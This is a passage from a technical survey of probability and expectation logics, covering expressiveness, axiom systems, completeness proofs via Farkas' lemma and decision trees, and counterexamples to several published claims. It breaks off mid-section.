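The table compares the calculus of French and colleagues, Riesz modal logic with agents and atomic sentences added, and the 2026 logic of Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár. Each entry shows whether some formula has the stated value in every model.

| Quantity | Aleatoric | Riesz | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's expectation of Alice's degree of belief | Yes | Yes | No |
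| The gap Bob expects between her degree of belief and his | No | Yes | No |
| A conditional probability | Yes | No | Yes |
| The larger of two agents' degrees of belief | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 if a probability is at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise | No | No | Yes |
| An agent's lower probability over the accessible worlds | No | No | Yes |

The aleatoric calculus cannot express thresholds or maxima because its clauses use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. As long as the weights and atomic values stay strictly between 0 and 1, a formula's value is a fixed ratio of polynomials in them, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 when a probability reaches 0.7 or have the kink that the maximum of two values has. Only certainty and possibility can be expressed by formulas whose value is always 0 or 1, because they depend on whether some weight or value reaches 0 or 1.

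To test whether α is less likely than β, one can repeatedly sample a fair choice between α and ¬β. Its value is ½ + ½(P(α) − P(β)), which is below one half exactly when α is less likely than β. The 2018 calculus has no constant for a fair choice, so the modeller must supply an atomic sentence with the value ½ at every world. The later logic in *Reasoning about Chance* has fair choice as a basic operation. French and colleagues suggest sampling β→α instead, and claim that the probability of it coming out true at least half the time tends to 0 exactly when α is less likely than β. This fails when α has the value 0.1 and β has the value 0.3, because β→α then has the value 0.73 and that probability tends to 1.

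In Riesz modal logic, the values also change continuously with the weights, so no formula is a threshold. A steep ramp, such as (n(φ − ½) ⊔ 0) ⊓ 1 with n large, can approximate one. In the machine test, n = 6 is enough. The ramp is 1 where Alice's degree of belief is 9/13 and 0 where it is 1/37, so Bob's average of it is exactly 0.26. But for every n there are other models in which a degree of belief falls on the slope. Furber and colleagues explain that adding operators for recursive definitions makes the logic expressive enough to interpret probabilistic CTL, a standard language for verifying random systems, whose formulas contain thresholds.

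Riesz modal logic has no general multiplication or division either. At a world that leads only to itself, the diamond changes nothing, and the other operations can build only piecewise linear functions, so no formula squares an arbitrary value. For an introspective agent, however, the formula ◇(p ⊓ ◇p) squares the probability of a true-or-false sentence p. The inner formula p ⊓ ◇p has the value ◇p at worlds where p is true and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the square of ◇p. Conditional probabilities cannot be produced this way, because division cannot be built from additions, multiplications, maxima and minima of the weights.

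The Łukasiewicz logics lack expectations of expectations because the grammar does not allow one probability operator inside another. Allowing accessibility operators inside a probability operator does not solve this. Suppose Bob considers two worlds that agree on every atomic sentence and on what everyone knows, but Alice's degree of belief in rain is 0.9 at one and 0.1 at the other. Whether Bob gives these worlds weights 0.3 and 0.7 or the reverse, every event the language can describe has the same probability for him, but his expectation of her degree of belief is 0.34 in the first case and 0.66 in the second.

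## Proving a threshold logic sound and complete

The truth clause for the threshold operator makes some formulas true at every world of every probabilistic Kripke model, and a sound and complete list of axioms proves exactly these formulas. Soundness is easy to check because each axiom is a simple fact about sums of weights. To prove completeness, logicians turn a consistent formula into systems of linear inequalities and use the solutions as the distributions of a model.

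### Axioms for probability

Fagin and colleagues gave the standard axioms for their language of linear inequalities. In its simplest form, the language describes a single distribution and does not allow one probability inside another. *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, by Halpern and Pucella, divides axioms of this kind into three groups, for propositional reasoning, linear inequalities and probability. The last four rows of the table make up the probability group.

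| Name | Axiom or rule |
|---|---|
| Propositional reasoning | All tautologies; from φ and φ→ψ, infer ψ |
| Linear inequalities | Every valid formula about linear inequalities |
| Non-negativity | P(φ) ≥ 0 |
| Total probability | P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a tautology |
| Additivity | P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ) = P(φ) |
| Equivalence | P(φ) = P(ψ) if φ↔ψ is a tautology |

The second row covers ordinary arithmetic. For example, if x ≥ 0.7 and y ≥ 0.6, then x + y ≥ 1.3, and this remains an axiom when probability terms replace x and y. The row contains infinitely many formulas, but an algorithm can recognise them.

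The axioms together imply, for example, that P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ). Additivity gives P(⊤∧φ) + P(⊤∧¬φ) = P(⊤). By equivalence, the terms on the left equal P(φ) and P(¬φ), and by total probability the right side is 1, so P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1.

In 1994 Fagin and Halpern extended the system to cover several agents, knowledge and nested beliefs. Each probability term now belongs to an agent and can contain any formula. The equivalence axiom becomes a rule that φ and ψ have equal probability whenever φ↔ψ is provable. The box □_i expresses agent i's knowledge and obeys the S5 axioms. Each of the four conditions on knowledge and probability from the section on building models has its own axiom. In the table, χ is any linear inequality about agent i's probabilities, or the negation of one.

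| Condition | Axiom |
|---|---|
| Consistency | □_i φ → P_i(φ) = 1 |
| Uniformity | χ → P_i(χ) = 1 |
| State-determined probability | χ → □_i χ |
| Objectivity | χ → χ′, where χ′ is the same claim about agent j's probabilities |

The axioms for state-determined probability and consistency together imply the one for uniformity, just as the conditions themselves do.

Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber define knowledge as probability 1, so they need no separate box. They keep the uniformity axiom, which in their system expresses introspection, and add P_i(φ) = 1 → φ. From these they derive all the S5 laws for certainty.

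### From a consistent formula to a model

As in ordinary modal logic, weak completeness follows if every consistent formula is satisfiable, meaning true at some world of some model.

The following steps build a model for a consistent formula φ in the logic that has nested probabilities but no separate box and none of the four conditions.

1. List the subformulas of φ and their negations. The list is finite.
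2. Take as worlds the maximal consistent subsets of the list. If φ has n subformulas, there are at most 2ⁿ of these. An atomic sentence is true at a world if it belongs to it. For each world u, let φ_u be the conjunction of the formulas in u.
3. Express every probability in terms of worlds. The axioms prove that any formula ψ on the list is equivalent to the disjunction of φ_u for all the worlds u that contain ψ. They also prove that no two of these conjunctions are true together. By additivity and equivalence, P_i(ψ) is therefore provably equal to the sum of P_i(φ_u) over those worlds.
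4. For each world w and agent i, write down a system of inequalities with an unknown x_u for each world u. An inequality about i's probabilities that belongs to w becomes an inequality about the unknowns, and a negated one becomes the opposite strict inequality. The unknowns must also be non-negative and add up to 1.
5. Show that the system has a solution, and let μ_i(w,u) be the value of x_u.
6. Prove the Truth Lemma, which states that a formula on the list is true at w exactly when it belongs to w. If this holds for ψ, then agent i's probability for ψ at w is the sum of x_u over the worlds that contain ψ. The inequalities in step 4 guarantee that this sum has the right size.

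Since φ is consistent, it belongs to some world, and by the Truth Lemma it is true there.

Step 5 depends on Farkas' lemma, a result from linear programming. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply some of the inequalities by positive numbers and add them up to get an impossible statement, such as 0 ≥ 0.1 or 0 > 0. Replacing each unknown x_u with the term P_i(φ_u) turns this calculation into a proof of a contradiction from the formulas in w. But w is consistent, so no such proof exists, and the system has a solution. *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation* adapts Fagin and colleagues' use of the lemma to inequalities between functions.

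### A contradiction and a near miss

Suppose an agent's probabilities meet three conditions:

P(p) ≥ 0.7, P(q) ≥ 0.6 and P(p∧q) ≤ 0.2.

Only p and q occur inside the probability terms, so we can group the worlds by the truth values of p and q. Let x₁ be the total weight of the worlds where both are true, x₂ of those where only p is true, x₃ of those where only q is true and x₄ of those where neither is true. The three conditions, together with non-negativity for x₄ and one half of total probability, add up as follows:

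```
  x1 + x2              ≥   0.7
  x1      + x3         ≥   0.6
 -x1                   ≥  -0.2
                 x4    ≥   0
 -x1 - x2 - x3 - x4    ≥  -1
 ------------------------------
  0                    ≥   0.1
```

Every unknown cancels, so the system has no solution. We turn the sum into a formal proof by replacing x₁ with P(p∧q), x₂ with P(p∧¬q), x₃ with P(¬p∧q) and x₄ with P(¬p∧¬q). We can then prove from additivity and equivalence that P(p) is the sum of the first two terms, that P(q) is the sum of the first and third, and that all four add up to 1. The axioms for linear inequalities justify the addition.

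If the third condition is instead P(p∧q) ≤ 0.3, the right-hand sides add up to 0 and the contradiction disappears. The only solution is then the weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0. By the r+s−1 rule, P(p∧q) must be at least 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3, so the threshold conditions can only hold with equality.

### Adding introspection

Suppose Ann's degree of belief in rain is below ½, but she gives probability at least ½ to its being at least ½. Without introspection, both claims can be true. At the actual world, she can divide her probability equally between two worlds where it doesn't rain, one where she is certain of rain and one where she is certain it will stay dry. With introspection, we can use the axioms to prove from the first claim that Ann is certain her degree of belief in rain is below ½, which contradicts the second.

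To build introspective models, one changes step 4. The system for agent i at w now has unknowns only for the worlds that contain the same formulas about i's probabilities as w, because the axioms prove that all other worlds have probability zero. These worlds all have the same system, so one solution can serve for all of them. Agent i then has the same distribution at each of these worlds and is certain of it.

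Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber also need every world in a group to have positive weight, and their printed proof makes the groups too small. It puts two worlds in the same group only if they prove the same formulas about i's probabilities, including formulas not on the list. For the formula p ∧ ¬(P_i(p) = 1), the world that contains p and ¬(P_i(p) = 1) proves P_i(p) > 0, because the agent never gives a truth probability zero. The world that contains ¬p and ¬(P_i(p) = 1) does not prove this, so the two fall into different groups. The first world is then alone in its group and has weight 1, which makes P_i(p) = 1 true there, even though that world contains ¬(P_i(p) = 1).

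The proof works if one compares only the formulas on the list and treats each equation as a pair of inequalities. For each world u in a group, φ_u is consistent and implies P_i(φ_u) > 0, so the group's system has a solution in which x_u is positive. Averaging these solutions, one for each world, gives a solution in which every weight is positive.

A common prior adds no further axioms. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber unfold a model with separate lotteries into an infinite tree with a single lottery. The truth of a formula with n levels of nested probability depends only on the first n levels of this tree. If the original model is finite, cutting the tree off below those levels and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 gives a finite model with a common prior. So every formula that is satisfiable in their models is satisfiable in a finite model with a common prior. This contradicts their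 conclusion that the logic of single lotteries lacks the finite model property, meaning that some satisfiable formula has no finite model. Their example of two agents who openly disagree shows only that no finite single-lottery model satisfies together all the formulas true in that example. Ruling out the disagreement requires common knowledge, which no single formula of this language expresses.

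### How large a model must be

The system of inequalities has one unknown for each combination of truth values, so 50 atomic sentences give about 10¹⁵ unknowns. But if a formula without nested probabilities contains r probability claims and has a model, it has one in which at most r+1 combinations have positive weight. Given any solution, we can replace each inequality with an equation that sets the expression to its value in that solution. Together with the requirement that the weights sum to 1, this gives r+1 equations, and by a standard theorem of linear programming they have a non-negative solution with at most r+1 positive entries. In the example above, r is 3, so four combinations are enough, and the solution uses three.

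Fagin and colleagues used a bound of this kind to prove that satisfiability is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in time polynomial in the problem's size. Here that answer is the r+1 combinations and their weights. The problem is also at least as hard as propositional satisfiability, because a propositional formula φ is satisfiable exactly when P(φ) > 0 is. Halpern and Pucella call it somewhat surprising that adding probabilities does not make satisfiability harder.

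Probabilities make satisfiability harder to decide for some restricted classes of formulas. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) studied whether any probability distribution gives each clause in a list its stated probability. A clause is a disjunction of atomic sentences and negated atomic sentences. The problem is NP-complete even when each clause has only two parts, although fast algorithms exist for that case without probabilities.

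Georgakopoulos and colleagues also relate the problem to finding the truth values that maximise the total weight of the true clauses. In the example with p and q, we can give each world 1 point if p is true, 1 point if q is true and −1 point if both are. No world scores more than 1, so the average score cannot exceed 1 under any distribution. But the three conditions require an average of at least 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1. The points are the multipliers from Farkas' lemma, and we check that no world scores too high by solving the maximisation problem.

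When beliefs can be nested, the construction still produces a finite model, although it may have exponentially many worlds. The logic is therefore decidable, because a computer can search for a proof of ¬φ and a finite model of φ at the same time, and one of the searches must succeed. Satisfiability is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) because the certainty operator obeys the modal logic KD, for which satisfiability is PSPACE-complete.

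### Infinitely many premises

The completeness proof covers one formula at a time, and no finitary system can do better. A system is finitary if every proof has finitely many steps and every rule has finitely many premises. Consider the infinite set of premises

P(p) > 0, P(p) ≤ 1, P(p) ≤ 1/2, P(p) ≤ 1/3, and so on.

Any finite part of this set can be satisfied by setting P(p) to 1/N, where 1/N is the smallest upper bound in that part. The whole set is unsatisfiable, because no positive real number is below every fraction 1/n. A contradiction follows from the set, but no sound finitary system can derive it, because a proof would use only finitely many premises. So strong completeness fails, as it does for logics of common knowledge.

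Heifetz and Mongin explain why the canonical model of ordinary modal logic does not work here. The infinite set above is consistent because no finite part of it is contradictory, so some maximal consistent set contains it. That maximal consistent set is a world in the canonical model, but no distribution at that world can make all of the set's formulas true. The finite list in step 1 avoids this problem.

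One remedy is to allow infinitary rules, which have infinitely many premises. With such a rule, we can infer from P(p) ≤ 1/n for every n that P(p) = 0, which contradicts P(p) > 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ognjanović and Rašković obtained a strongly complete system for thresholds in 1999, with an extra operator Q_F for "the probability belongs to the set F". One of its rules lets us infer Q_F φ → ψ from the premises P(φ) = a → ψ for every number a in F. Goldblatt's 2010 system for a related logic is also strongly complete. Logan's PEDAL, which a later section relates to probabilistic programs, needs an infinitary rule too.

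The drawback is that proofs can be infinite. Nobody can write out such a proof in full, and a computer can no longer find every theorem by listing finite proofs. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* keeps all formulas finite and allows only proofs to be infinite. Martin Meier's 2012 logic for type spaces also allows infinitely long formulas, so a single formula can state all the upper bounds on P(p).

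Another remedy keeps proofs finite but restricts probabilities to the values 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 for a fixed n. A positive probability is then at least 1/n, so P(p) > 0 contradicts P(p) ≤ 1/(n+1) and the infinite set is no longer a counterexample. But the permitted values may not include those the model needs. In the machine test, Bob's weights of 0.18, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.72 are all multiples of 1/50. Alice conditions the same weights on the test result and gets degrees of belief of 9/13 and 1/37, neither of which is a multiple of 1/50. To include all of these numbers, n would have to be a multiple of 24,050.

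Zhou (2014), in *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces*, notes that when probabilities are unrestricted, compactness fails even if the language has only finitely many thresholds. Compactness is the principle that a set of formulas is satisfiable if all its finite subsets are. The thresholds ½ and 1 are enough for a counterexample. Suppose the agent is certain that no two of the sentences a, p₁, p₂, p₃, … are true together, gives p₁ positive probability, and gives each disjunction a∨pₖ probability exactly ½. Then every pₖ has the same positive probability, ½ − P(a), which is impossible for infinitely many mutually exclusive sentences. But any finite subset of these conditions is satisfiable, because finitely many pₖ can share a small enough probability.

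These examples depend on strict inequalities such as "greater than 0", which is the negation of "at most 0". *Probability Logic* (2018) proves a form of compactness for positive formulas, which make "at least" and "at most" claims without negating them. If every finite subset of a set of positive formulas is satisfiable, the whole set has a model, but the model's probabilities may be only finitely additive.

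### Thresholds without addition

Heifetz and Mongin set themselves a harder task by using threshold operators alone. Their language has no formula for the sum of two probabilities, so the axioms for linear inequalities are not available. They start from a system based on one by Robert Aumann. Apart from propositional logic, its principles are:

- B≥0 φ and B≥r ⊤
- B≥r(φ∧ψ) ∧ B≥s(φ∧¬ψ) → B≥(r+s) φ, if r+s is at most 1
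- ¬B≥r(φ∧ψ) ∧ ¬B≥s(φ∧¬ψ) → ¬B≥(r+s) φ, if r+s is at most 1
- B≥r φ → ¬B≥s ¬φ, if r+s is more than 1
- if φ↔ψ is provable, so is B≥r φ ↔ B≥r ψ.

These principles are sound but incomplete. For example, they are not enough to prove that if φ∧ψ has probability at most 0.2 and φ∧¬ψ has probability at most 0.3, then φ has probability at most 0.5. For any positive rational ε, one can derive from the premises that the two probabilities are less than 0.2 + ε and 0.3 + ε, and therefore that φ has probability less than 0.5 + 2ε. But no finite proof derives the exact bound from these approximations. In 1998 Heifetz and Mongin left open whether adding this one principle would make the system complete.

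#### Counting true sentences

Heifetz and Mongin's solution is a rule about two lists of sentences. Suppose it is provable that the number of true sentences in the list φ₁, …, φₘ always equals the number in the list ψ₁, …, ψₙ. The two lists then have the same total probability. So if each φᵢ has probability at least aᵢ, and each ψⱼ except the last has probability at most bⱼ, the last has probability at least

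(a₁ + … + aₘ) − (b₁ + … + bₙ₋₁).

The rule can replace the whole calculation about p and q. The list p, q always contains as many true sentences as the list p∨q, p∧q. Each list has two if both p and q are true, one if only one of them is true, and none if neither is. Since P(p) ≥ 0.7, P(q) ≥ 0.6 and P(p∨q) ≤ 1, the rule gives P(p∧q) ≥ 0.3, which contradicts P(p∧q) ≤ 0.2.

The rule in effect lets the logic add probabilities without an addition symbol. When Farkas' lemma requires multiplying an inequality by 3, the corresponding sentence appears three times in the list. Clearing denominators turns rational multipliers into whole numbers. Heifetz and Mongin prove completeness by combining a version of the lemma with finite sublanguages. Their construction also gives an algorithm for deciding whether a formula is valid.

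The 1998 paper states the principle as an axiom, with the claim about equal numbers as the "if" part of an implication, but this axiom is unsound. With one sentence in each list, it becomes (φ↔ψ) → (B≥r φ → B≥r ψ). At w1 in the machine test, the machine is faulty and the test is positive, so "positive" and "fault" are both true. Bob gives "positive" probability 0.26 but "fault" only 0.2, so the axiom fails there for r = 0.26. The principle is sound as a rule that applies only when the claim about equal numbers is provable, because the claim is then true at every world.

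Similar conditions had appeared in probability theory. Bruno de Finetti asked whether a few simple conditions on the relation "at least as probable as" guarantee that some probability measure agrees with it. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg gave a counterexample and supplied the missing condition, which also compares two lists of events where each world belongs to as many events in one list as in the other.

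Halpern and Pucella represent an agent's uncertainty as a set of probability distributions. The upper probability of a sentence is the least upper bound of its probabilities under those distributions. Suppose a bag contains 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Blue and yellow each have upper probability 0.7, and so does "blue or yellow", so upper probability is not additive. Halpern and Pucella replace additivity with an axiom that counts how many sentences are true at each world. If at least k of the sentences φ₁, …, φₘ are true at every world, and at least k+n of them are true wherever φ is true, then the upper probabilities of φ₁, …, φₘ add up to at least k plus n times the upper probability of φ. Their other axioms are those of Fagin and colleagues, and satisfiability remains NP-complete.

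#### Zhou's limit rule

Zhou keeps the simple principles listed above and fills the gap with a different rule. If γ → B≥s φ is provable for every rational s below r, then so is γ → B≥r φ. In the example with 0.2 and 0.3, the simple principles prove that ¬φ has probability at least s for every s below 0.5. The rule then gives ¬φ probability at least 0.5, so φ has probability at most 0.5.

Zhou claims only weak completeness for the system, even though the rule has infinitely many premises. The rule applies to provable implications from a single formula γ, and no single formula can contain the infinitely many upper bounds in the counterexample to strong completeness. Zhou's basic system proves the same formulas as Heifetz and Mongin's, since both are sound and weakly complete for the same models. Zhou's system has simple axioms and avoids Heifetz and Mongin's complicated rule, but its proofs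 can be infinite, whereas theirs are finite.

For type spaces, Zhou adds the two introspection laws for threshold operators. With finitely many atomic sentences and thresholds, the logic for a single agent has only finitely many maximal consistent sets. The logic for two agents has as many as there are real numbers, because each further level of the agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs can add information.

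Zhou also asks whether probabilistic belief determines knowledge. The combined system has S5 for the box and three axioms connecting it with belief, under which an agent knows each of its own threshold beliefs, knows when it lacks one, and is certain of whatever it knows. Suppose two boxes, □ and □′, both satisfy these axioms for the same beliefs. If □φ is true, □□φ is true by axiom 4, so the agent is certain of □φ. By the first connecting axiom, □′ applies to this certainty. The agent can be certain of □φ only if □φ is true, because otherwise □¬□φ would be true and the agent would be certain of ¬□φ. So □′□φ is true, and hence □′φ. The same argument works in reverse, so the two boxes agree.

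However, no formula about beliefs defines knowledge. In a model with one world w, where p is true, the agent is certain of p and knows it. We can add a world v where p is false, make each world accessible from both, and let the agent give w probability 1 at both. Since v has probability zero, every formula about beliefs keeps its truth value at w, but the agent no longer knows p there.

### Knowing the value of a term

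Someone with partial data may be fairly confident of a patient's diagnosis. *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (Wang 2026) adds an operator for this kind of confidence. The language has terms, such as t for the diagnosis, whose values can vary from world to world. The formula Kv_i≥η(t) is true if agent i assigns probability at least η to exactly one value of t. If the agent assigns probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15 to three diagnoses, the formula is true for η = 0.6, even if the most probable diagnosis is wrong.

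Wang allows only values of η above ½, so that two diagnoses cannot both reach the threshold. Without this restriction, lowering η could make a true formula false. For example, with probabilities 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21, exactly one diagnosis reaches a threshold of 0.4, but two reach 0.3. The threshold for ordinary sentences can still be any rational number from 0 to 1.

The new operator complicates step 4 of the completeness proof, because a maximal consistent set determines which terms are equal but not their values. Wang therefore splits each set into several versions, one for each assignment of values that fits its equations, and gives each version its own unknown weight. Kv_i≥η(t) is true if the versions that give t some particular value have a total weight of at least η, and false if the total is below η for every value.

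Wang's basic axioms may not guarantee that these systems have solutions. The proof therefore removes every maximal consistent set for which some agent's system has no solution. Each removal takes unknowns out of the remaining systems, which may then become unsolvable, so the procedure repeats until every remaining system has a solution. For each removed set, Wang adds an axiom that denies the combination of beliefs that made its system unsolvable. The completeness theorem holds for the enlarged axiom system, which depends on the formula under study.

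Wang proves that the basic axioms are sound but leaves open whether the added axioms are. They are not sound in general, because the construction provides only as many values as there are terms. If t is the only term, it has only one possible value. Every agent is then certain of that value, so the construction removes every set that contains ¬Kv_i≥η(t). The added axiom for the formula Kv_i≥0.6(t) is equivalent to the formula itself, which is not valid because an agent may think two values equally likely. Adding a second value would fix this case but would not by itself prove that the added axioms are sound for formulas with more terms.

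Wang suggests using Farkas' lemma to replace the added axioms. When a system of linear inequalities has no solution, the lemma gives multipliers that certify this, and it may be possible to turn each certificate into a proof from a fixed list of axioms. Fagin and colleagues' axioms for linear inequalities already allow this for probabilities alone.

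## Proving a logic of averages sound and complete

Logicians usually axiomatise a logic by listing formulas that are always true. In the aleatoric calculus, such a list would leave out almost everything of interest. If x is the toss of a fair coin, even x→x has a value of only ¾. A formula without expectation operators always has the value 1 only if it is true however the tosses land, as (x ? ⊤ : ⊤) is. French points out that such formulas contain no element of chance.

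French and colleagues therefore axiomatise equations. The equation α ≃ β is valid if α and β have the same value at every world of every model. For example, x∧y ≃ y∧x is valid, but x∧x ≃ x is not. Łukasiewicz logic does not need separate equations, because φ↔ψ has the value 1 exactly when φ and ψ have equal values, but the aleatoric calculus has no such connective.

A system of equations is complete in the weaker sense if it proves every valid equation, and in the stronger sense if it also proves whatever follows from given equations. In ordinary logic, the two are equivalent for finite sets of premises, because one can turn such a set into the "if" part of a single formula. But an equation cannot have another equation as its "if" part. For example, no value of x satisfies the premise x∨¬x ≃ x∧¬x, because the left side exceeds the right by 1 − 2x(1−x), which is at least ½. A system complete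 in the stronger sense would therefore have to derive ⊤ ≃ ⊥ from this premise. The results below on the aleatoric calculus concern only the weaker sense.

### Axioms for a single world

Without expectation operators, a formula's value depends on one world only. French and colleagues give seven axioms for this fragment:

| Name | Equation |
|---|---|
| Id | x ≃ x |
| Ignore | (x ? y : y) ≃ y |
| Always | (⊤ ? x : y) ≃ x |
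| Never | (⊥ ? x : y) ≃ y |
| Vacuous | (x ? ⊤ : ⊥) ≃ x |
| Tree | ((x ? y : z) ? p : q) ≃ (x ? (y ? p : q) : (z ? p : q)) |
| Swap | (x ? (y ? p : q) : (y ? r : s)) ≃ (y ? (x ? p : r) : (x ? q : s)) |

The rules allow one to reverse an equation, to chain equations together, and to substitute equal formulas for a variable.

The swap axiom means that the order of two independent tests does not matter. To check it, let each letter also stand for its formula's value. The left side is

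x·(y·p + (1−y)·q) + (1−x)·(y·r + (1−y)·s),

and the right side is

y·(x·p + (1−x)·r) + (1−y)·(x·q + (1−x)·s).

Both multiply out to xy·p + x(1−y)·q + (1−x)y·r + (1−x)(1−y)·s.

The proof that x∧y ≃ y∧x shows the axioms at work:

1. By definition, x∧y is (x ? y : ⊥).
2. Vacuous and ignore turn this into (x ? (y ? ⊤ : ⊥) : (y ? ⊥ : ⊥)).
3. Swap turns that into (y ? (x ? ⊤ : ⊥) : (x ? ⊥ : ⊥)).
4. Vacuous and ignore simplify the result to (y ? x : ⊥), which is y∧x.

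### Completeness by decision trees

The completeness proof first turns each formula into a decision tree, in which every test is a single variable and every branch ends in ⊤ or ⊥. The tree axiom breaks up compound tests. For example, ¬(x∧y) is ((x ? y : ⊥) ? ⊥ : ⊤), which becomes (x ? (y ? ⊥ : ⊤) : ⊤).

A path through the tree is a list of outcomes, and its probability is the product of the outcomes' probabilities. The formula's value is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end in ⊤. In the last example, these paths are "x, not y" and "not x", so the value is x(1−y) + (1−x) = 1 − xy.

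Two paths with the same outcomes in a different order have the same probability, so exchanging their leaves does not change the formula's value. The axioms can prove this. In the tree

(x ? (x ? α : β) : (x ? γ : δ)),

the path "x, not x" leads to β and the path "not x, x" leads to γ. Swap, with x in place of y, exchanges β and γ and leaves everything else where it was. For longer paths, one uses ignore and swap to rearrange the tests, makes the exchange, and then undoes the rearrangement.

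French and colleagues next use the ignore axiom to give any two trees the same tests in the same positions. They then claim that if the two formulas have equal values, one can pair the paths of one tree with those of the other so that paired paths contain the same outcomes and end in the same leaf. This claim is false when some paths are longer than others. Consider these trees:

- (x ? (x ? ⊥ : ⊤) : (x ? (y ? ⊥ : ⊥) : ⊥))
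- (x ? (x ? ⊥ : ⊥) : (x ? (y ? ⊤ : ⊤) : ⊥))

The two trees have the same tests in the same positions, and both have the value x(1−x). But the first has one path to ⊤, "x, not x", while the second has two, "not x, x, y" and "not x, x, not y". The probability of the first tree's path equals the sum of the probabilities of the second tree's two paths, so the paths cannot be paired.

Padding the trees repairs the proof. The ignore axiom lets one replace any leaf ℓ with (y ? ℓ : ℓ), and one repeats this until all paths in both trees test any given variable the same number of times. In the example, every path then tests x twice and y once. The first tree's ⊤ becomes two leaves, on the paths "x, not x, y" and "x, not x, not y", and two exchanges turn the first tree into the second.

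This always works because the path probabilities in padded trees are linearly independent. Suppose x is the only variable and every path tests it n times. A path on which x comes out true k times has probability xᵏ(1−x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If a linear combination of these terms, with coefficients c₀, …, cₙ, is zero for every x between 0 and 1, then dividing it by (1−x)ⁿ and setting t = x/(1−x) gives c₀ + c₁t + … + cₙtⁿ. This polynomial is zero for every positive t, so every coefficient is zero. With several variables, the same argument works one variable at a time.

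Two padded trees with equal values therefore have the same number of ⊤ leaves for each combination of outcomes. Swap puts their tests in the same order, and leaf exchanges then make them identical. So the seven axioms prove every valid equation of the one-world fragment. The proof also gives an algorithm that decides whether an equation is valid by padding both trees and comparing their numbers of ⊤ leaves for each combination of outcomes.

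### Axioms for expectations

French and colleagues add five axioms for the conditional expectation operator. With the second axiom's neighbour A2 set aside for a moment, they are:

- A0: ((x ? y : z) | c)_i ≃ ((x | c)_i ? (y | x∧c)_i : (z | ¬x∧c)_i)
- A1: (⊥ | x)_i ∧ (x | y)_i ≃ (⊥ | x∨y)_i
- A3: (⊤ | x)_i ≃ ⊤
- A4: (x | ⊥)_i ≃ ⊤

The formula (⊥ | x)_i has the value 1 if agent i considers x impossible and 0 otherwise. A1 therefore means that x∨y is impossible exactly when both x and y are.

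A0 is the main axiom, and French and colleagues compare it to axiom K. It lets the agent split an expectation into the case where x comes out true and the case where it does not. Setting c to ⊤ and z to ⊥ gives

E_i(x∧y) ≃ (E_i x ? (y | x)_i : (⊥ | ¬x)_i).

If the agent considers ¬x possible, the last formula has the value 0. If not, E_i x is 1, so the last formula has no weight. Either way,

E_i(x∧y) = E_i x · (y | x)_i.

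Dividing by E_i x, when it is positive, gives the usual definition of conditional probability.

The remaining axiom, A2, contains a mistake in the extended version of the paper, where it reads

(⊥ | x)_i ≃ ((⊥ | x)_i ? (⊥ | x)_i : ¬(⊥ | x)_i).

If the agent considers x possible, the left side is 0 but the right side is 1. The intended axiom is probably

(⊥ | x)_i ≃ (⊥ | x)_i ∧ (⊥ | x)_i,

which means that the formula's value equals its own square and is therefore 0 or 1. With this correction, all five axioms are sound.

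### The completeness conjecture

In 2018 French and colleagues conjectured that the axioms for expectations are also complete. They hoped to reduce every formula to a canonical form, as in the one-world proof, but reported that the necessary constructions were hard to find. French's 2025 paper mentions the modal system without reporting a proof. It leaves completeness open even for its own one-world system, which has a fixed-point operator.

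The conjecture is false for the axioms as listed, even with A2 corrected. A counterexample is

(⊥ | x)_i ≃ (⊥ | x∧x)_i.

This equation is valid because a number is zero exactly when its square is zero. An agent therefore considers x∧x impossible exactly when it considers x impossible.

One can show that the axioms do not prove the equation by reinterpreting the formulas in a different number system, where all the axioms and rules hold but the equation fails. This system adds to the real numbers a positive quantity ε that is smaller than every positive real number and whose square is 0. The value of a formula is now a number a + bε between 0 and 1. The clause for (α ? β : γ) stays the same. The value of (α | β)_i is 1 if β has value 0. Otherwise, it is the real part of α's value, which leaves out the multiple of ε.

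The seven one-world axioms still hold, because they use only ordinary laws of addition and multiplication. The others hold too:

- In A0, both sides are 1 if c is 0. Otherwise, both sides are x₀y₀ + (1−x₀)z₀, where x₀, y₀ and z₀ are the real parts. The product x∧c can be 0 even though c is not, but only if x₀ is 0, and then the branch with that condition has no weight. The same applies to ¬x∧c.
- In A1, both sides are 1 if x and y are both 0, and 0 otherwise.
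- The corrected A2, A3 and A4 follow directly from the definition.

But if x is ε, then x is not 0 while x∧x is 0, so (⊥ | x)_i has the value 0 and (⊥ | x∧x)_i has the value 1. Since the rules preserve equality in this number system, the equation cannot be proved from the axioms. One could add it as an axiom, but whether the larger system would be complete is an open question.

### Translating into Łukasiewicz logic

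Logicians have proved completeness for the probability logic of Hájek, Godo and Esteva, which combines formulas Pr(φ) by Łukasiewicz's connectives. Besides axioms for the two underlying logics, it needs only these principles:

- Pr(φ→ψ) → (Pr(φ) → Pr(ψ))
- Pr(¬φ) ↔ ¬Pr(φ)
- Pr(φ∨ψ) ↔ ((Pr(φ) → Pr(φ∧ψ)) → Pr(ψ))
- if φ is provable, so is Pr(φ).

The third principle expresses additivity. In the machine test, Bob gives "fault" probability 0.2, "positive" 0.26 and both 0.18. The inner implication has the value 1 − 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.98, and the outer one has the value 1 − 0.98 + 0.26 = 0.28, which is his probability for "fault or positive".

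The completeness proof treats probabilities as if they were unrelated truth values and then adds the laws of probability as premises. Dubois and colleagues work through it for a version in which the sentences inside Pr are built from boxed sentences □φ. The steps are the same in both versions:

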